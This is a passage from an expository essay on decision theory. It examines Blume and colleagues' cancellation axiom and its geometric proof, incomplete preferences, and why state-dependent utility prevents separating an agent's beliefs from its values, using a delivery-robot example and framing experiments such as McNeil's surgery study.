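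Textbooks usually prevent jumps with a different axiom, the Archimedean axiom: if x ≻ y ≻ z, then some lottery between x and z is better than y, and some other lottery between them is worse. Blume and colleagues reject it because it fails for reasonable agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent considers three states and is sure only that the first is at least as likely as the second, and the second at least as likely as the third. It prefers one bet to another only if the first bet is worth at least as much under every probability distribution that fits this ordering. It then prefers a one-dollar bet on the first state to the same bet on the second, and the bet on the second to the same bet on the third. Yet it doesn't prefer any lottery between the first and third bets to the second bet. If the first two states each have probability ½, the second bet is worth 50 cents, but a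 lottery that gives the first bet with probability r is worth only 50r cents. This agent, which satisfies A3, has an expected-utility representation with a set of probabilities, so an axiom that excluded it would be too strong.

### How the proof works

The proof turns programs into vectors and preferences into geometry. Give each program one coordinate for every pair of an atom and a primitive choice. The coordinate is 1 if the program makes that choice in that atom, and 0 otherwise. (With lotteries, it is the probability of the choice.) The robot with two corridors needs four coordinates:

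| Program | Locked, right | Locked, left | Unlocked, right | Unlocked, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Equivalent programs have the same vector, and the agent is indifferent between them, so replacing programs with their vectors loses no information about its preferences. Two lists match atom by atom exactly when their vectors have the same sum. For example, a + b and c + d both equal (1, 1, 1, 1).

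Each preference x ≽ y gives a difference x − y. For the robot, a − c is (0, 0, 1, −1), which stands for going right instead of left when the door is unlocked. The difference a − d is (1, −1, 0, 0), the same change when the door is locked. All sums of non-negative multiples of the differences from all the preferences form a *cone*, a region that extends from the origin without end.

The cone might now contain too much. Adding up preferred differences could produce a difference x − y although the agent does not hold that x ≽ y. The central step of the proof uses cancellation to show that this never happens:

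1. Suppose that x − y is a sum of preferred differences x₁ − y₁, …, xₙ − yₙ with non-negative weights.
2. Without lotteries, every coordinate of these differences is 0, 1 or −1, so there are also weights that are fractions. Multiplying by a common denominator gives whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ and m, with m positive, for which k₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + kₙ(xₙ − yₙ) = m(x − y).
3. Make one list with kᵢ copies of each xᵢ and m copies of y, and another with kᵢ copies of each yᵢ and m copies of x. By the equation in step 2, the two lists have the same sum, so they match.
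4. Since xᵢ ≽ yᵢ in all the earlier pairs, and every leftover pair sets y against x, A2′ gives x ≽ y.

The proof needs A2′ in step 4 because m may be greater than one. With lotteries, the weights can be any real numbers, and the independence condition replaces steps 2 to 4.

A standard theorem of geometry then supplies the numbers. A *half-space* is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, including the boundary. One can describe it by a vector u: it consists of every vector z whose product u·z, the sum of the products of their coordinates, is at least 0. Every closed cone short of the whole space is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it. Without lotteries, this cone is closed because finitely many differences generate it. With lotteries, it is closed because of A3. (The printed proof gives these two reasons in each other's places.)

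Each vector u has one coordinate for every pair of an atom and a choice, so it is a table of numbers u(atom, choice). Let x(δ) be the choice that program x makes in atom δ. Then x ≽ y exactly when

Σ u(δ, x(δ)) ≥ Σ u(δ, y(δ))

for every u that describes a half-space containing the cone, where the sums run over the atoms. An agent with complete preferences needs only one such u, provided that every strict preference lies strictly inside its half-space. For the robot, the following numbers work: 3 for going right when the door is locked, 1 for going right when it is unlocked, and 0 for going left in either case. Program a then scores 4, c scores 3, d scores 1 and b scores 0.

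The logician Dana Scott used the same idea in 1964 for judgements of comparative probability. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains that Scott wrote each event as a vector of zeros and ones, and used cancellation to show that a flat boundary separates the differences between more and less likely events from the differences between equally likely ones. The vector describing the boundary gives the probabilities.

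The numbers u(atom, choice) do not yet make an expected utility, because the value of a choice may vary from one atom to another. Blume and colleagues deal with this by taking the atoms as states and redefining an outcome as a pair of an atom and a choice. Going right with the door locked and going right with it unlocked then count as different outcomes, even if both trips take four minutes. Each number can now be split into a probability for the atom and a utility for the outcome, and any positive probabilities will do. The same method yields their Theorem 4, for problems where the outcomes are fixed in advance, but that theorem needs extra axioms.

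### Agents that have not made up their minds

A single expected utility cannot represent incomplete preferences, because it would rank any two programs, including those that the agent cannot compare. The representation therefore uses a set of utilities, a set of probabilities, or both. In this representation, x ≽ y only if x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every pair (u, p) in the set. If x has the higher expected utility under some pairs and y has the higher under others, then neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds.

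Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them, though the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour, as Savage recognized. An agent that has to choose will choose something in either case. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish them. If an agent is indifferent between two routes, making one slightly faster should lead it to choose that one. If it cannot compare them, saving a few seconds may not affect its choice.

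Blume and colleagues allow the set to vary only in its utilities or only in its probabilities. The atoms can serve as states in the first case, but generally not in the second. The simplest example where they can't has no tests and two primitive choices, a and b, that the agent cannot compare. Without tests, there is only one atom. If it were the only state, its probability would be 1, and a single utility function would then rank a and b. So the representation needs a second state. Suppose a leads to outcome o₁ in state s₁ and to o₂ in state s₂, b does the reverse, and o₁ has a higher utility than o₂. A probability that puts all its weight on s₁ favours a, and one that puts all its weight on s₂ favours b. With both probabilities in the set, neither choice is at least as good as the other.

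The states s₁ and s₂ agree on every fact about the outside world and differ only in how the agent might make up its mind. The general construction works in the same way. A *completion* is a ranking that keeps all the agent's existing comparisons, fills in all the missing ones and satisfies A2. Blume and colleagues define each state as an atom paired with a completion. Each completion has its own probability distribution over states, which puts all its weight on the states that contain that completion. The agent is thus uncertain both about which tests are true and about what it would prefer after settling every comparison.

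If several utility functions are allowed instead, the agent in the example needs only one state, with one function that favours a and another that favours b. Blume and colleagues conjecture that the atoms always suffice in this case, but the proof in their appendix constructs a representation that uses only the atoms.

The same geometry applies when an agent has complete preferences but an observer has seen only some of its comparisons. Each completion is then a hypothesis about the comparisons the observer hasn't seen. The mathematics is the same whether the agent is undecided or the observer hasn't finished questioning it, so the observer has to record which comparisons the agent declined to make.

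### Learning a fact and settling a preference

Because states record both kinds of uncertainty, an agent can learn in two ways. Suppose the robot prefers going right to going left whether or not the door is locked, but has not decided between c, which goes right only if the door is locked, and d, which goes right only if it is unlocked.

The robot may find out that the door is locked. Its new preferences are its old preferences given the test "the door is locked", and Blume and colleagues prove that ordinary conditioning represents them. One discards every probability distribution in the set that assigned zero to the test, and conditions the others on the test. The utility function stays the same. Program c now amounts to going right and d to going left, so the robot prefers c, although it never settled the original question.

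Alternatively, the robot may decide, after reflection, that c is at least as good as d. This adds that comparison to its preferences, plus any others that A2′ then requires. If the robot with nine programs had started with all three rows of its table open, settling the first two would have settled the third. Conditioning represents this change too, but here the robot conditions on an event about itself, that its completion ranks c at least as high as d.

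The second kind of conditioning only eliminates possibilities. Each probability in the set puts all its weight on one completion, so conditioning either leaves it unchanged or eliminates it. The robot never assigns a probability of, say, 70 per cent to discovering that it prefers c. Both kinds of learning also take place within a fixed language, so neither can give the robot a new test.

### Whether a real agent would satisfy the axiom

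Blume and colleagues acknowledge that A2′ and A2† may seem too much to expect of agents with logical blind spots. They reply that an agent doesn't have to know about cancellation or try to satisfy it. If it maximizes expected utility over states of its own, its preferences satisfy the axiom automatically, so preferences that violate the axiom have no expected-utility representation. They also point out that with lotteries and complete preferences, the axiom is equivalent to assumptions that economists already accept.

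The first reply shows that an expected-utility maximizer already satisfies cancellation. It gives no reason to think that a particular person or trained network is one, which is what an observer would like to find out. An agent can also have ordinary reasons to violate the axiom. Suppose that the robot doesn't care which corridor it takes but dislikes stopping to check the door. It then ranks a and b, which need no check, above c and d, which do. But a, b and c, d are matching lists, so cancellation requires a robot with a ≽ c to have d ≽ b. This robot violates the axiom because it cares about the effort of carrying out the program, which the vectors leave out. An observer could add primitive choices such as "turn right after checking the door", but only after realizing that the robot dislikes checking.

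Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) write in *Sequential Language-based Decisions* that how reasonable cancellation is depends on whether the function from atoms to choices captures "everything decision-theoretically relevant" about a program. They call the axiom's power "quite amazing" but find it "not particularly intuitive", and they want to break it down into weaker axioms that people can judge separately. With lotteries, splitting it into transitivity, independence and the other axioms already achieves much of this for single-step programs. Without lotteries, the nine programs show that the obvious weaker axioms don't together imply cancellation. Later theories have kept the axiom. *Subjective Causality* (2024), for instance, uses it as a first axiom.

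Logic is another obstacle to satisfying cancellation, which compares programs in every atom that the agent's theory allows. Deciding whether an atom or a test is consistent with a theory is NP-complete in general. An agent that fails to notice that two complicated tests are equivalent may prefer one program to another that does exactly the same thing, and so violate the axiom. Blume and colleagues can weaken the axiom for such agents by replacing atoms with arbitrary assignments of "true" and "false" to a finite list of tests, including assignments that break the rules of logic. Fewer lists of programs then match, so the agent has fewer chances to violate the axiom.

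An agent with limited computation can still satisfy cancellation. Suppose it cannot consider a million atoms, so it scores each program on a sample of a hundred. If it uses the same hundred every time, it still adds up one number per atom, so it satisfies cancellation and treats the other atoms as null. If it draws a new sample for each comparison, its errors vary between comparisons, and it may well violate the axiom. An observer who finds a few violations in a trained network would therefore want to check whether they persist when the network repeats the comparisons.

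Checking the axiom thoroughly is also hard for the observer. A2 is an infinite series of conditions, one for each length of list. Proposition 2 of the 2021 paper shows that, for a finite set of programs, only finitely many of these conditions matter. There are finitely many possible preference relations on a finite set, and each new condition can only rule more of them out, so beyond some length N, further conditions rule out nothing new. The proof gives no value for N, and Blume and colleagues have not proved a bound on it in terms of the number of programs.

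The geometry limits how many *different* comparisons a violation requires. With m atoms and n primitive choices, the differences between programs occupy a space of m(n − 1) dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem for cones, m(n − 1) + 1 different comparisons are enough to exhibit any violation, though some may have to be repeated. This bound is five for the robot with nine programs, whose violation needed only three. With ten unrelated tests and three choices, the bound is 2,049, and the observer would have to find those comparisons among all comparisons of 3¹⁰²⁴ programs that behave differently from one another.

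Even the case of a single test is not fully understood. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (2023) treats preferences over pairs, the form programs take when there are only two atoms. According to the paper, finding the simplest sufficient set of cancellation conditions is a longstanding open problem. An observer can thus use a few well-chosen comparisons to refute the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility, but has no similarly short way to confirm it.

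## Why beliefs and utilities cannot be separated

The theorem gives a number u(atom, choice) for every primitive choice in every atom, and the agent ranks programs as if it added these numbers up. A planner acting on the agent's behalf also needs to know how far each number reflects the agent's belief that the atom is likely, and how far it reflects the value of the choice in that atom. Because of a step near the end of the proof, the theorem doesn't supply a utility determinate enough for this purpose, so the case for rescuing reward inference relied on a false assumption.

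### One number, many ways to split it

To finish the proof, Blume and colleagues pick a probability p that is positive on every atom. Any such p will do. They then define the utility as

v(atom, choice) = u(atom, choice) / p(atom).

Multiplying v by p gives u, so expected utility under p and v ranks the programs as before. The preferences therefore constrain only the product of probability and utility.

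Take the robot that ranks its four programs in the order a, c, d, b. Program a always goes right and b always goes left, while c goes right only if the door is locked and d goes right only if it is unlocked. Suppose u is 0.7 for going right when the door is locked, 0.3 for going right when it is unlocked, and 0 for going left. The four programs then score 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Here are two ways to split these numbers:

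| | Equal stakes | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the door is locked | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Value of going right if it is locked | 1 | 7 |
| Value of going right if it is unlocked | 1 | 1/3 |

On the equal-stakes reading, the robot thinks the door is probably locked, and it values being in the correct corridor equally whether or not the door is locked. On the unequal-stakes reading, it thinks the door is probably unlocked but cares much more about being in the correct corridor if the door is locked, perhaps because turning back on a rough floor wears out its wheels. Program c has an expected utility of 0.7 on both readings (0.7 × 1 or 0.1 × 7), and d has 0.3 on both (0.3 × 1 or 0.9 × 1/3).

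More questions about programs would not show which of the two readings is correct, although lotteries do narrow the possible values. Without lotteries, the values 3 and 1 fit the robot's ranking as well as 0.7 and 0.3 do. If the robot is indifferent between c and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of a and a 30 per cent chance of b, the two values must be in the ratio 7 to 3. Blume and colleagues show that complete preferences over programs with lotteries fix every program's expected utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. But an expected utility is a sum of products of probabilities and utilities, and the two readings agree on every product.

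The zero point of the utility scale is also arbitrary in each atom separately. Adding 5 to the value of both corridors when the door is locked raises every program's score by the same amount, so no preference changes. An observer therefore cannot learn from the ranking whether the robot would rather find the door locked or unlocked, and a planner with a key could not use the ranking to decide whether to unlock the door.

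### What another planner would do

Suppose a planner now routes parcels for the robot. The planner has the building's maintenance records, which show that the door is locked two times in ten. It uses the robot's utility, but replaces the robot's probability with this correct one. Researchers who infer rewards usually hope to use a utility this way, to serve what the agent wants without copying its mistakes.

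| Program | Equal stakes | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| a (always right) | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| c (right only if locked) | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| d (right only if unlocked) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| b (always left) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If another machine needs the right corridor part of the time, the planner may have to choose between c and d. It chooses d under the equal-stakes utility and c under the unequal-stakes utility, even though the robot's preferences over programs are the same in both columns.

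There are many readings besides these two. Let q be the robot's probability that the door is locked. Going right is worth 0.7/q if the door is locked and 0.3/(1 − q) if it isn't. For a planner who thinks the door is locked with probability 0.2, c is better than d exactly when q is below 7/19 (about 0.37). So the better choice depends on q, which the preferences do not determine.

Program a still comes first in both columns, because dividing by a positive probability cannot change which choice has the highest value within an atom. A planner that can check every test and make any choice in any atom will therefore find the same best program on every reading. So will a planner that shares the robot's beliefs, since it ranks programs as the robot does. The best program can differ between readings when a planner corrects the beliefs and must also give up something in one atom to gain something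 in another. A planner faces such trade-offs when its resources are limited, or when it can't inspect a door before choosing a corridor.

### What the theorem's authors concede

Blume and colleagues acknowledge that one drawback of their finite framework is that they have "no uniqueness results". They add that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense in this framework only if the chosen outcomes have "some justification external to our theory". Treating "right corridor, door locked" as an outcome is a legitimate way to prove that a representation exists, but it gives no reason to think the agent sees its options that way.

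They attribute the lack of uniqueness to the small number of choices, and contrast their framework with Savage's theory, which has infinitely many states and uncountably many acts.

This explanation covers only part of the difficulty. A richer set of choices can narrow the robot's probability for "locked" from anything above one half to exactly 0.7, but only if we already assume that the right corridor is worth the same in both cases. *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) shows that Savage's theory has the same problem. Take any probability and utility that fit an agent's preferences, and choose a positive number k(s) for each state s. Divide the utility of every outcome in state s by k(s), multiply the probability of s by k(s), and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The new pair fits the preferences equally well. With k = 1/7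 for "locked" and k = 3 for "unlocked", this turns the equal-stakes reading into the unequal-stakes one. Savage's probability is unique only if utility is required to be the same in every state, and his axioms do not imply that it is.

An observer who can also invent states has even more ways to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent's preferences. In *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, Grabiszewski (2016) keeps the outcomes fixed and asks when new states can make an agent look like an expected-utility maximizer. The result requires complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options, and each outcome must have an option that yields it for certain. The only substantial condition is that an option with several possible outcomes must rank strictly between its best and worst outcomes whenever those two differ in value.

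The construction assigns each option a number that matches its place in the ranking, then gives the option's possible outcomes probabilities that make their average value equal that number. It defines a state as a complete list of what every option would yield, and treats the options as independent. For Ellsberg's urn, Grabiszewski gives the bets on red, green, "green or blue" and "red or blue" the values 3, 1, 4 and 2, with a win worth 5 and a loss worth 0. The bets must then win with probability 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Of the sixteen resulting states, only three are possible when someone draws a single ball, and their combined probability is just 0.18. However, adding one state that a single draw cannot produce is enough to account for the ranking, and its probability can be arbitrarily small. Grabiszewski cites Joseph Kadane's similar account of Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, in which the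 participant thinks there is a very small chance that the experimenter is malevolent.

Some preferences still fail the test. Grabiszewski imagines a traveller, Ann, who knows that a holiday in Georgia would be good and that one in Hawaii could be good or bad. She picks Hawaii to find out what it is like, so she ranks the uncertain trip above a certain good one, and so above its own best outcome. An experimenter can also add bets to check whether the agent treats the invented states as possible. Otherwise, an expected-utility representation alone rules out very little, and Grabiszewski notes that neither the new states nor their probabilities are unique.

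Programs remove some of this freedom, but cancellation is a condition on sums of u, so it doesn't constrain how to divide each u into a belief and a value.

### The husband's bet

Economists call this problem *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome may vary with the state in which it occurs. The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). As Karni and colleagues retell it, a man who loves his wife learns that she needs a routine but dangerous operation. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him if she died. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets alone would conclude that he thinks she is more likely than not to survive.

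In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) calls the husband Mr Smith and makes him a surgeon, so his wife has good reason to want his honest opinion of her chances of survival. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, and x dollars are worth x to him if she lives. What an observer can learn from his bets depends on what money would be worth to him if she died.

If her death would make him more cautious, x dollars might be worth only √x to him after it. Suppose he can win $100 by betting either on her death, which has a probability of 50 per cent, or on an event that has a probability of 10 per cent and can occur only if she lives. The bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the bet on the other event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the other event. If the prize is $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death. His two choices imply opposite views about which event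 is more likely. This violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer who varied the prize would notice that something was wrong.

An observer would also notice if grief made him dislike worldly goods. He would then prefer less money to more if she died, and would rather bet on something impossible than on her dying.

But suppose he would merely enjoy everything half as much if she died. Every bet on her survival is then worth twice as much to him as the same bet on her death, whatever the prize. He satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and an observer following Savage's method infers that he gives her a two-in-three chance of surviving. The observer cannot detect the error from his bets. The same is true of the robot on the unequal-stakes reading, with a factor of 21 instead of 2.

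Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from such preferences to beliefs is that the agent gives a probability above zero to any event in which it cares what happens. We cannot infer from the preferences alone that the agent thinks one event is more likely than another.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The natural remedy is to let the observer specify the outcomes. Blume and colleagues do this in their Theorem 4, for problems where the outcomes are obvious, such as insurance or investments that pay out in money. Their theorem requires the richer language with lotteries. They have no counterpart for programs without lotteries and expect one would be hard to obtain.

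They treat a set O of outcomes as a subset of the primitive choices, so that "receive $50,000" is itself something the agent can choose. Cancellation and the axiom against sudden jumps stay in place, and three more axioms join them:

- Some outcome is best and some outcome is worst. Given any test that is not null, no primitive choice ranks above the best outcome or below the worst (A4).
- The agent ranks outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, in the same order given any test that is not null (A5+).
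- The agent can compare any two of these lotteries (A6+).

The mention of lotteries in the last two axioms matters. Suppose an agent hasn't settled whether t is more or less likely than not, so it can't compare a bet on t with a bet against t. The bet against t pays the best outcome if t is false and the worst if t is true, and the agent is indifferent between this bet and some middling outcome. If the probability of t is below one half, the middling outcome must be closer in utility to the best outcome than to the worst. If the probability is above one half, it must be closer to the worst. No single utility function fits both cases, even though the agent ranks the plain outcomes in the same order whether or not t holds.

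Given all the axioms, the proof finds both the probability and the utility. It sets the value of the worst outcome to 0 in every atom and scales the values so that those of the best outcome sum to 1 over all the atoms. The probability of an atom is then the value of the best outcome in that atom. The utility of any other outcome is the number r for which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with probability r of the best outcome and 1 − r of the worst. By A5+, r is the same in every atom.

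In the robot example, let going right be the best outcome and going left the worst. Going right has the values 0.7 and 0.3, which already add up to 1, so the robot's probability that the door is locked is 0.7. A middle corridor with the values 0.35 and 0.15 would lie halfway between the other two whether or not the door is locked, so it would satisfy A5+ and have a utility of one half. With the values 0.35 and 0.2, it would lie halfway if the door is locked and two thirds of the way up if it isn't, which violates A5+, much as the cautious husband violates Savage's axiom.

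This does not decide in favour of equal stakes, because the robot also satisfies A4, A5+ and A6+ on the unequal-stakes reading. It must, since the axioms are conditions on preferences and its preferences are the same on both readings. The axioms require the values of outcomes to keep the same proportions from atom to atom. On the unequal-stakes reading, going right is worth 7 and the middle corridor 3.5 if the door is locked, and they are worth 1/3 and 1/6 if it is unlocked, so the middle corridor is worth half as much as going right in both cases. The probability of 0.7 comes from the further assumption that the best outcome is worth the same amount in every atom, which no preference between programs could confirm or refute.

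### The choice of outcomes

Blume and colleagues' share-purchase example shows that the representation depends on the list of outcomes. An agent has no tests and three primitive choices: receive $50,000, receive nothing, or buy 100 shares of Alphabet. It ranks the shares between the two sums of money. With no tests, there is only one atom. If that atom were the only state, and $50,000 and nothing were the only outcomes, the shares would have to lead to one of those outcomes, and the agent would be indifferent between the shares and that sum. It isn't, so the representation needs two states, one in which the shares yield $50,000 and one in which they yield nothing. Each state can have a probability of one half.

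Blume and colleagues interpret these as states in which Alphabet is a good or a bad investment, although the agent's language cannot express this. Another agent might have the test "Alphabet is a good investment" and regard the shares as equivalent to $50,000 if the test is true and to nothing if it is false. Both agents get the same representation.

The representation would also be the same for an agent that was certain the shares would earn a moderate sum. Since the list contains only $50,000 and nothing, the construction has to express any value in between as a gamble between the two. The probability of one half then measures how good the shares are to the agent, and need not reflect any uncertainty. Adding more sums of money to the list would not change this in the general proof, because the proof represents every primitive choice outside O as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

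Even when the outcomes are fully listed as sums of money, an observer must choose a currency for them. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between betting on either rate for the same prize in yen. If a yen is worth the same to the agent in both states, the agent must think the states equally likely. But a dollar buys twice as many yen at the rate of 200, so when the prize is in dollars, the agent values a bet on that rate twice as highly as a bet on the other. If a dollar is instead worth the same to the agent in both states, its probability for the rate of 200 is two thirds. The agent's preferences satisfy the axioms in either currency, so an observer who writes O in yen and one who writes it in dollars will attribute different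 beliefs to the same agent.

Sometimes there are good grounds for assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. A small sum of money is worth about the same to most people whichever colour of ball comes out of an urn. It is harder to find such an outcome for a robot. Battery charge, for example, is worth more when a locked door makes the robot's trip longer. The grounds for the assumption have to come from knowledge of how the agent works or what it needs, which is the outside justification that Blume and colleagues ask for.

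Describing outcomes more fully does not help either. The value of "right corridor, door locked" cannot vary with the state of the door, since the outcome already includes it. But the robot can never receive that outcome while the door is unlocked, so no outcome is left that it could receive in both states and compare. Baccelli observes that a theory in which no outcome occurs in two states merely loses the means to express the problem. In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) raise the related difficulty that when states resolve all uncertainty, the preferences the theory needs may no longer be observable. They propose using *contingencies* instead, which can leave some things open, so that an agent's preferences over plans that depend on them are observable at least in principle. Atoms are much like contingencies, since they settle only the tests in the language.

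### Asking about imaginary odds

If an agent's ordinary preferences cannot separate its beliefs from its values, an observer might ask for another kind of preference. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences that the agent would have if the states had specified hypothetical probabilities. Its consistency axiom requires these to agree with the agent's actual preferences within any one state.

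The observer might ask the robot how it would rank c and d if a fair coin decided whether the door was locked. With equal stakes, each program is worth 0.5, so the robot is indifferent. With unequal stakes, c is worth 3.5 and d about 0.17. In that case, the observer can use lotteries to measure how much more the robot values c, and finds a ratio of 21 to 1. Because the coin is fair, this is also the ratio of the underlying values. The robot's actual preferences put the products of probability and value in the ratio 7 to 3. Dividing 7/3 by 21 gives odds of 1 to 9 that the door is locked, or a probability of 0.1.

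This works only if the robot adopts the stated odds. Suppose it ignores them and gives the same answers as before, in the ratio 7 to 3. The observer takes that to be the ratio of the values, divides 7/3 by 7/3, and concludes that the robot thinks the door equally likely to be locked or unlocked. If the observer had stipulated a probability of 0.9, the result would have been 0.9. The observer gets back the probability they stipulated, and the robot has not violated the consistency axiom.

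*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it does not guarantee a unique belief. In an older system, which Karni and Schmeidler drafted in 1980 and published in 2016 as *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, the agent instead compares lotteries that can assign any probabilities to pairs of a state and a prize. Its preferences must satisfy the usual axioms for lotteries across all of these comparisons together, which rules out a robot that ignores the stated odds. The probability is then unique, at least among states in which the agent cares what it gets. This probability may differ from the standard one even when the agent's preferences look state-independent. On the unequal-stakes reading, for instance, this method would give 0.1 where Theorem 4 gives 0.7.

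However, no one can observe these preferences in choices. The robot can choose a corridor, but it can't choose between "door locked, going right" and "door unlocked, going right", because it doesn't control the door. Baccelli argues in the 2015 paper that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices in this way. Choices can still provide some evidence if the agent can influence the door. If it gives up battery charge to make a locked door less likely, it reveals something about how it compares the two cases.

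In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that the problem can be solved even for agents with no influence over events, contrary to what had become the accepted view in the literature. But *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) describes a further source of ambiguity, act-dependence, which arises if the agent's probabilities can vary with what it chooses. Act-dependence adds infinitely many more representations of the same preferences. All of these remedies need information that a ranking of programs does not contain. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with less than a ranking, and it has its own ambiguity when the agent's beliefs are unknown.

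### Tests that make no difference

The ambiguity is at its worst for null tests, where the agent is indifferent to what a program does if the test is true. Let the test be "someone is lying in the left corridor", and suppose that the robot doesn't mind whether a program sends it left or right in that case. For each atom in which the test is true,

p(atom) × [v(atom, right) − v(atom, left)] = 0.

One of the two factors must be zero, so either the robot is certain that nobody is lying there or it doesn't care whether it drives into someone. An engineer would want to know which is true, but the robot's preferences over programs are the same in both cases.

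Baccelli gives the example of a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election, but regards this as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She won't put any money on him, so her bets suggest that she gives him no chance. Baccelli calls an event *cognitively* null if the agent gives it no chance of happening, and *conatively* null if the agent doesn't care what it receives if the event happens. Savage's theory treats every null event as cognitively null, but nothing in his axioms justifies this.

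The two constructions by Blume and colleagues give null atoms opposite meanings. In the general proof, every atom that the agent's theory allows has a positive probability, so a null atom is one where the agent doesn't care what happens. In the proof of Theorem 4, an atom's probability is the value of the best outcome there, which is zero for a null atom, so a null atom is one that the agent considers impossible. These meanings follow from how each proof assigns probabilities, so neither is evidence about what the robot believes or cares about.

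Hypothetical questions can sometimes distinguish disbelief from not caring. If the robot prefers to go right when asked to suppose that someone is lying in the left corridor, its actual indifference came from disbelief. If it remains indifferent, it doesn't care, and its answers don't show how likely it thinks the situation is.

Blume and colleagues mention a simpler option, adding an axiom that no test consistent with the agent's theory is null. The agent's theory would then rule out every null test, so an observer could infer the theory from the agent's preferences. The observer would conclude that the robot believes the left corridor is always clear. If the robot instead doesn't care about the person on the floor, better sensors won't make it stop.

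## Telling a mistaken agent from one with different values

An agent that chooses differently after someone rewords its options may not have noticed that both wordings describe the same thing, or it may have noticed and care about the wording anyway. An observer inferring the agent's rewards would want to correct the mistake but respect the value. Blume and colleagues deal with rewording through the agent's theory, the set of tests it takes to be true whatever happens.

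### Surgery or radiation

Their main example is an experiment that McNeil and colleagues published in 1982. Participants chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read how many of 100 patients would be alive at three points in time, and the other read how many would be dead.

| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
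| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Eighteen per cent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the mortality figures. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in 100 would choose differently depending on which figures they saw.

The test t₁ checks whether the survival figures are true, and t₂ checks whether the mortality figures are true. The first group in effect compares "if t₁ then surgery else z" with "if t₁ then radiation else z", where z can be any program that is the same in both. The second group makes the same comparison with t₂ in place of t₁.

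Blume and colleagues build t₁ and t₂ from primitive tests such as "90 of 100 patients live through the post-operative period" and "10 of 100 patients die in the post-operative period". The connection between these two statements depends on what "live" and "die" mean, not on the rules for "and" and "not", so it has to come from the agent's theory. If the theory contains it, the two groups' programs are equivalent, and cancellation requires the same preference in both cases.

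If the theory does not include the equivalence of t₁ and t₂, the agent allows for atoms in which only one of them is true. Suppose surgery scores 2 points more than radiation over the atoms where only t₁ is true, 2 points less over those where only t₂ is true, and the same everywhere else. The agent then prefers surgery given t₁ and radiation given t₂, while maximizing expected utility with a single utility function. An observer who assumed that the agent saw the two sets of figures as equivalent would have to conclude that its values changed with the wording.

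However, the same choices could come from a patient who knows that the figures agree but hates to choose an operation described by its deaths. Her theory contains the equivalence, so she violates cancellation. An observer who leaves the equivalence out of the patient's theory will describe her as having missed it. To tell the two patients apart, the observer could point out that the figures agree and ask again. A patient who had missed the equivalence should now choose the same treatment under both wordings, while one who hates the wording may not.

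### Insurance against disease

Johnson and colleagues found a different kind of inconsistency in 1993. People would pay more for hypothetical insurance that covered hospital stays for any disease than for any reason, even though the second also covers accidents. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler took this as a failure of *extensionality*, the principle that two descriptions of the same event should have the same probability. In their *support theory*, people judge descriptions rather than events, and a description that spells out an event's parts gets at least as much support as one that doesn't.

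Let d be the test "a disease will put me in hospital" and r the test "something will put me in hospital". An insurance buyer whose theory contains "if d then r" must consider r at least as likely as d. Without that link, the buyer could give d a probability of 10 per cent and r 6 per cent, and pay more for a policy that covers only disease than for one that covers any cause.

Johnson and colleagues found that people valued the itemized policy more than the general one. A model can reproduce this finding only if its buyer fails to infer "damage" from "storm damage" or "fire damage." Blume and colleagues describe the mistake differently, in a way that can't produce this result. Their buyer knows that storm damage and fire damage are kinds of damage, but doesn't know that the list of kinds is complete. For this buyer, "damage" is true whenever an item on the list is true, and perhaps in other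 states as well, so the general policy is worth at least as much as the itemized one.

Some apparent mistakes have simpler explanations. More employees join a pension plan when they have to fill in a form to leave it than when they have to fill one in to join. Blume and colleagues suggest that an employee may not see that doing nothing under one rule has the same result as filling in the form under the other. But an employee who dislikes forms will do nothing under both rules without being mistaken.

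Another of their examples includes a check for misunderstanding. Benartzi and Thaler asked people to divide their savings between two funds, one of which held only stocks. Many split the money equally, whether the other fund held only bonds or a mixture of stocks and bonds. Since people might not have understood the words "stock" and "bond", the researchers replaced them with the returns each choice would produce, and got the same answers.

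### Agents that make mistakes in logic

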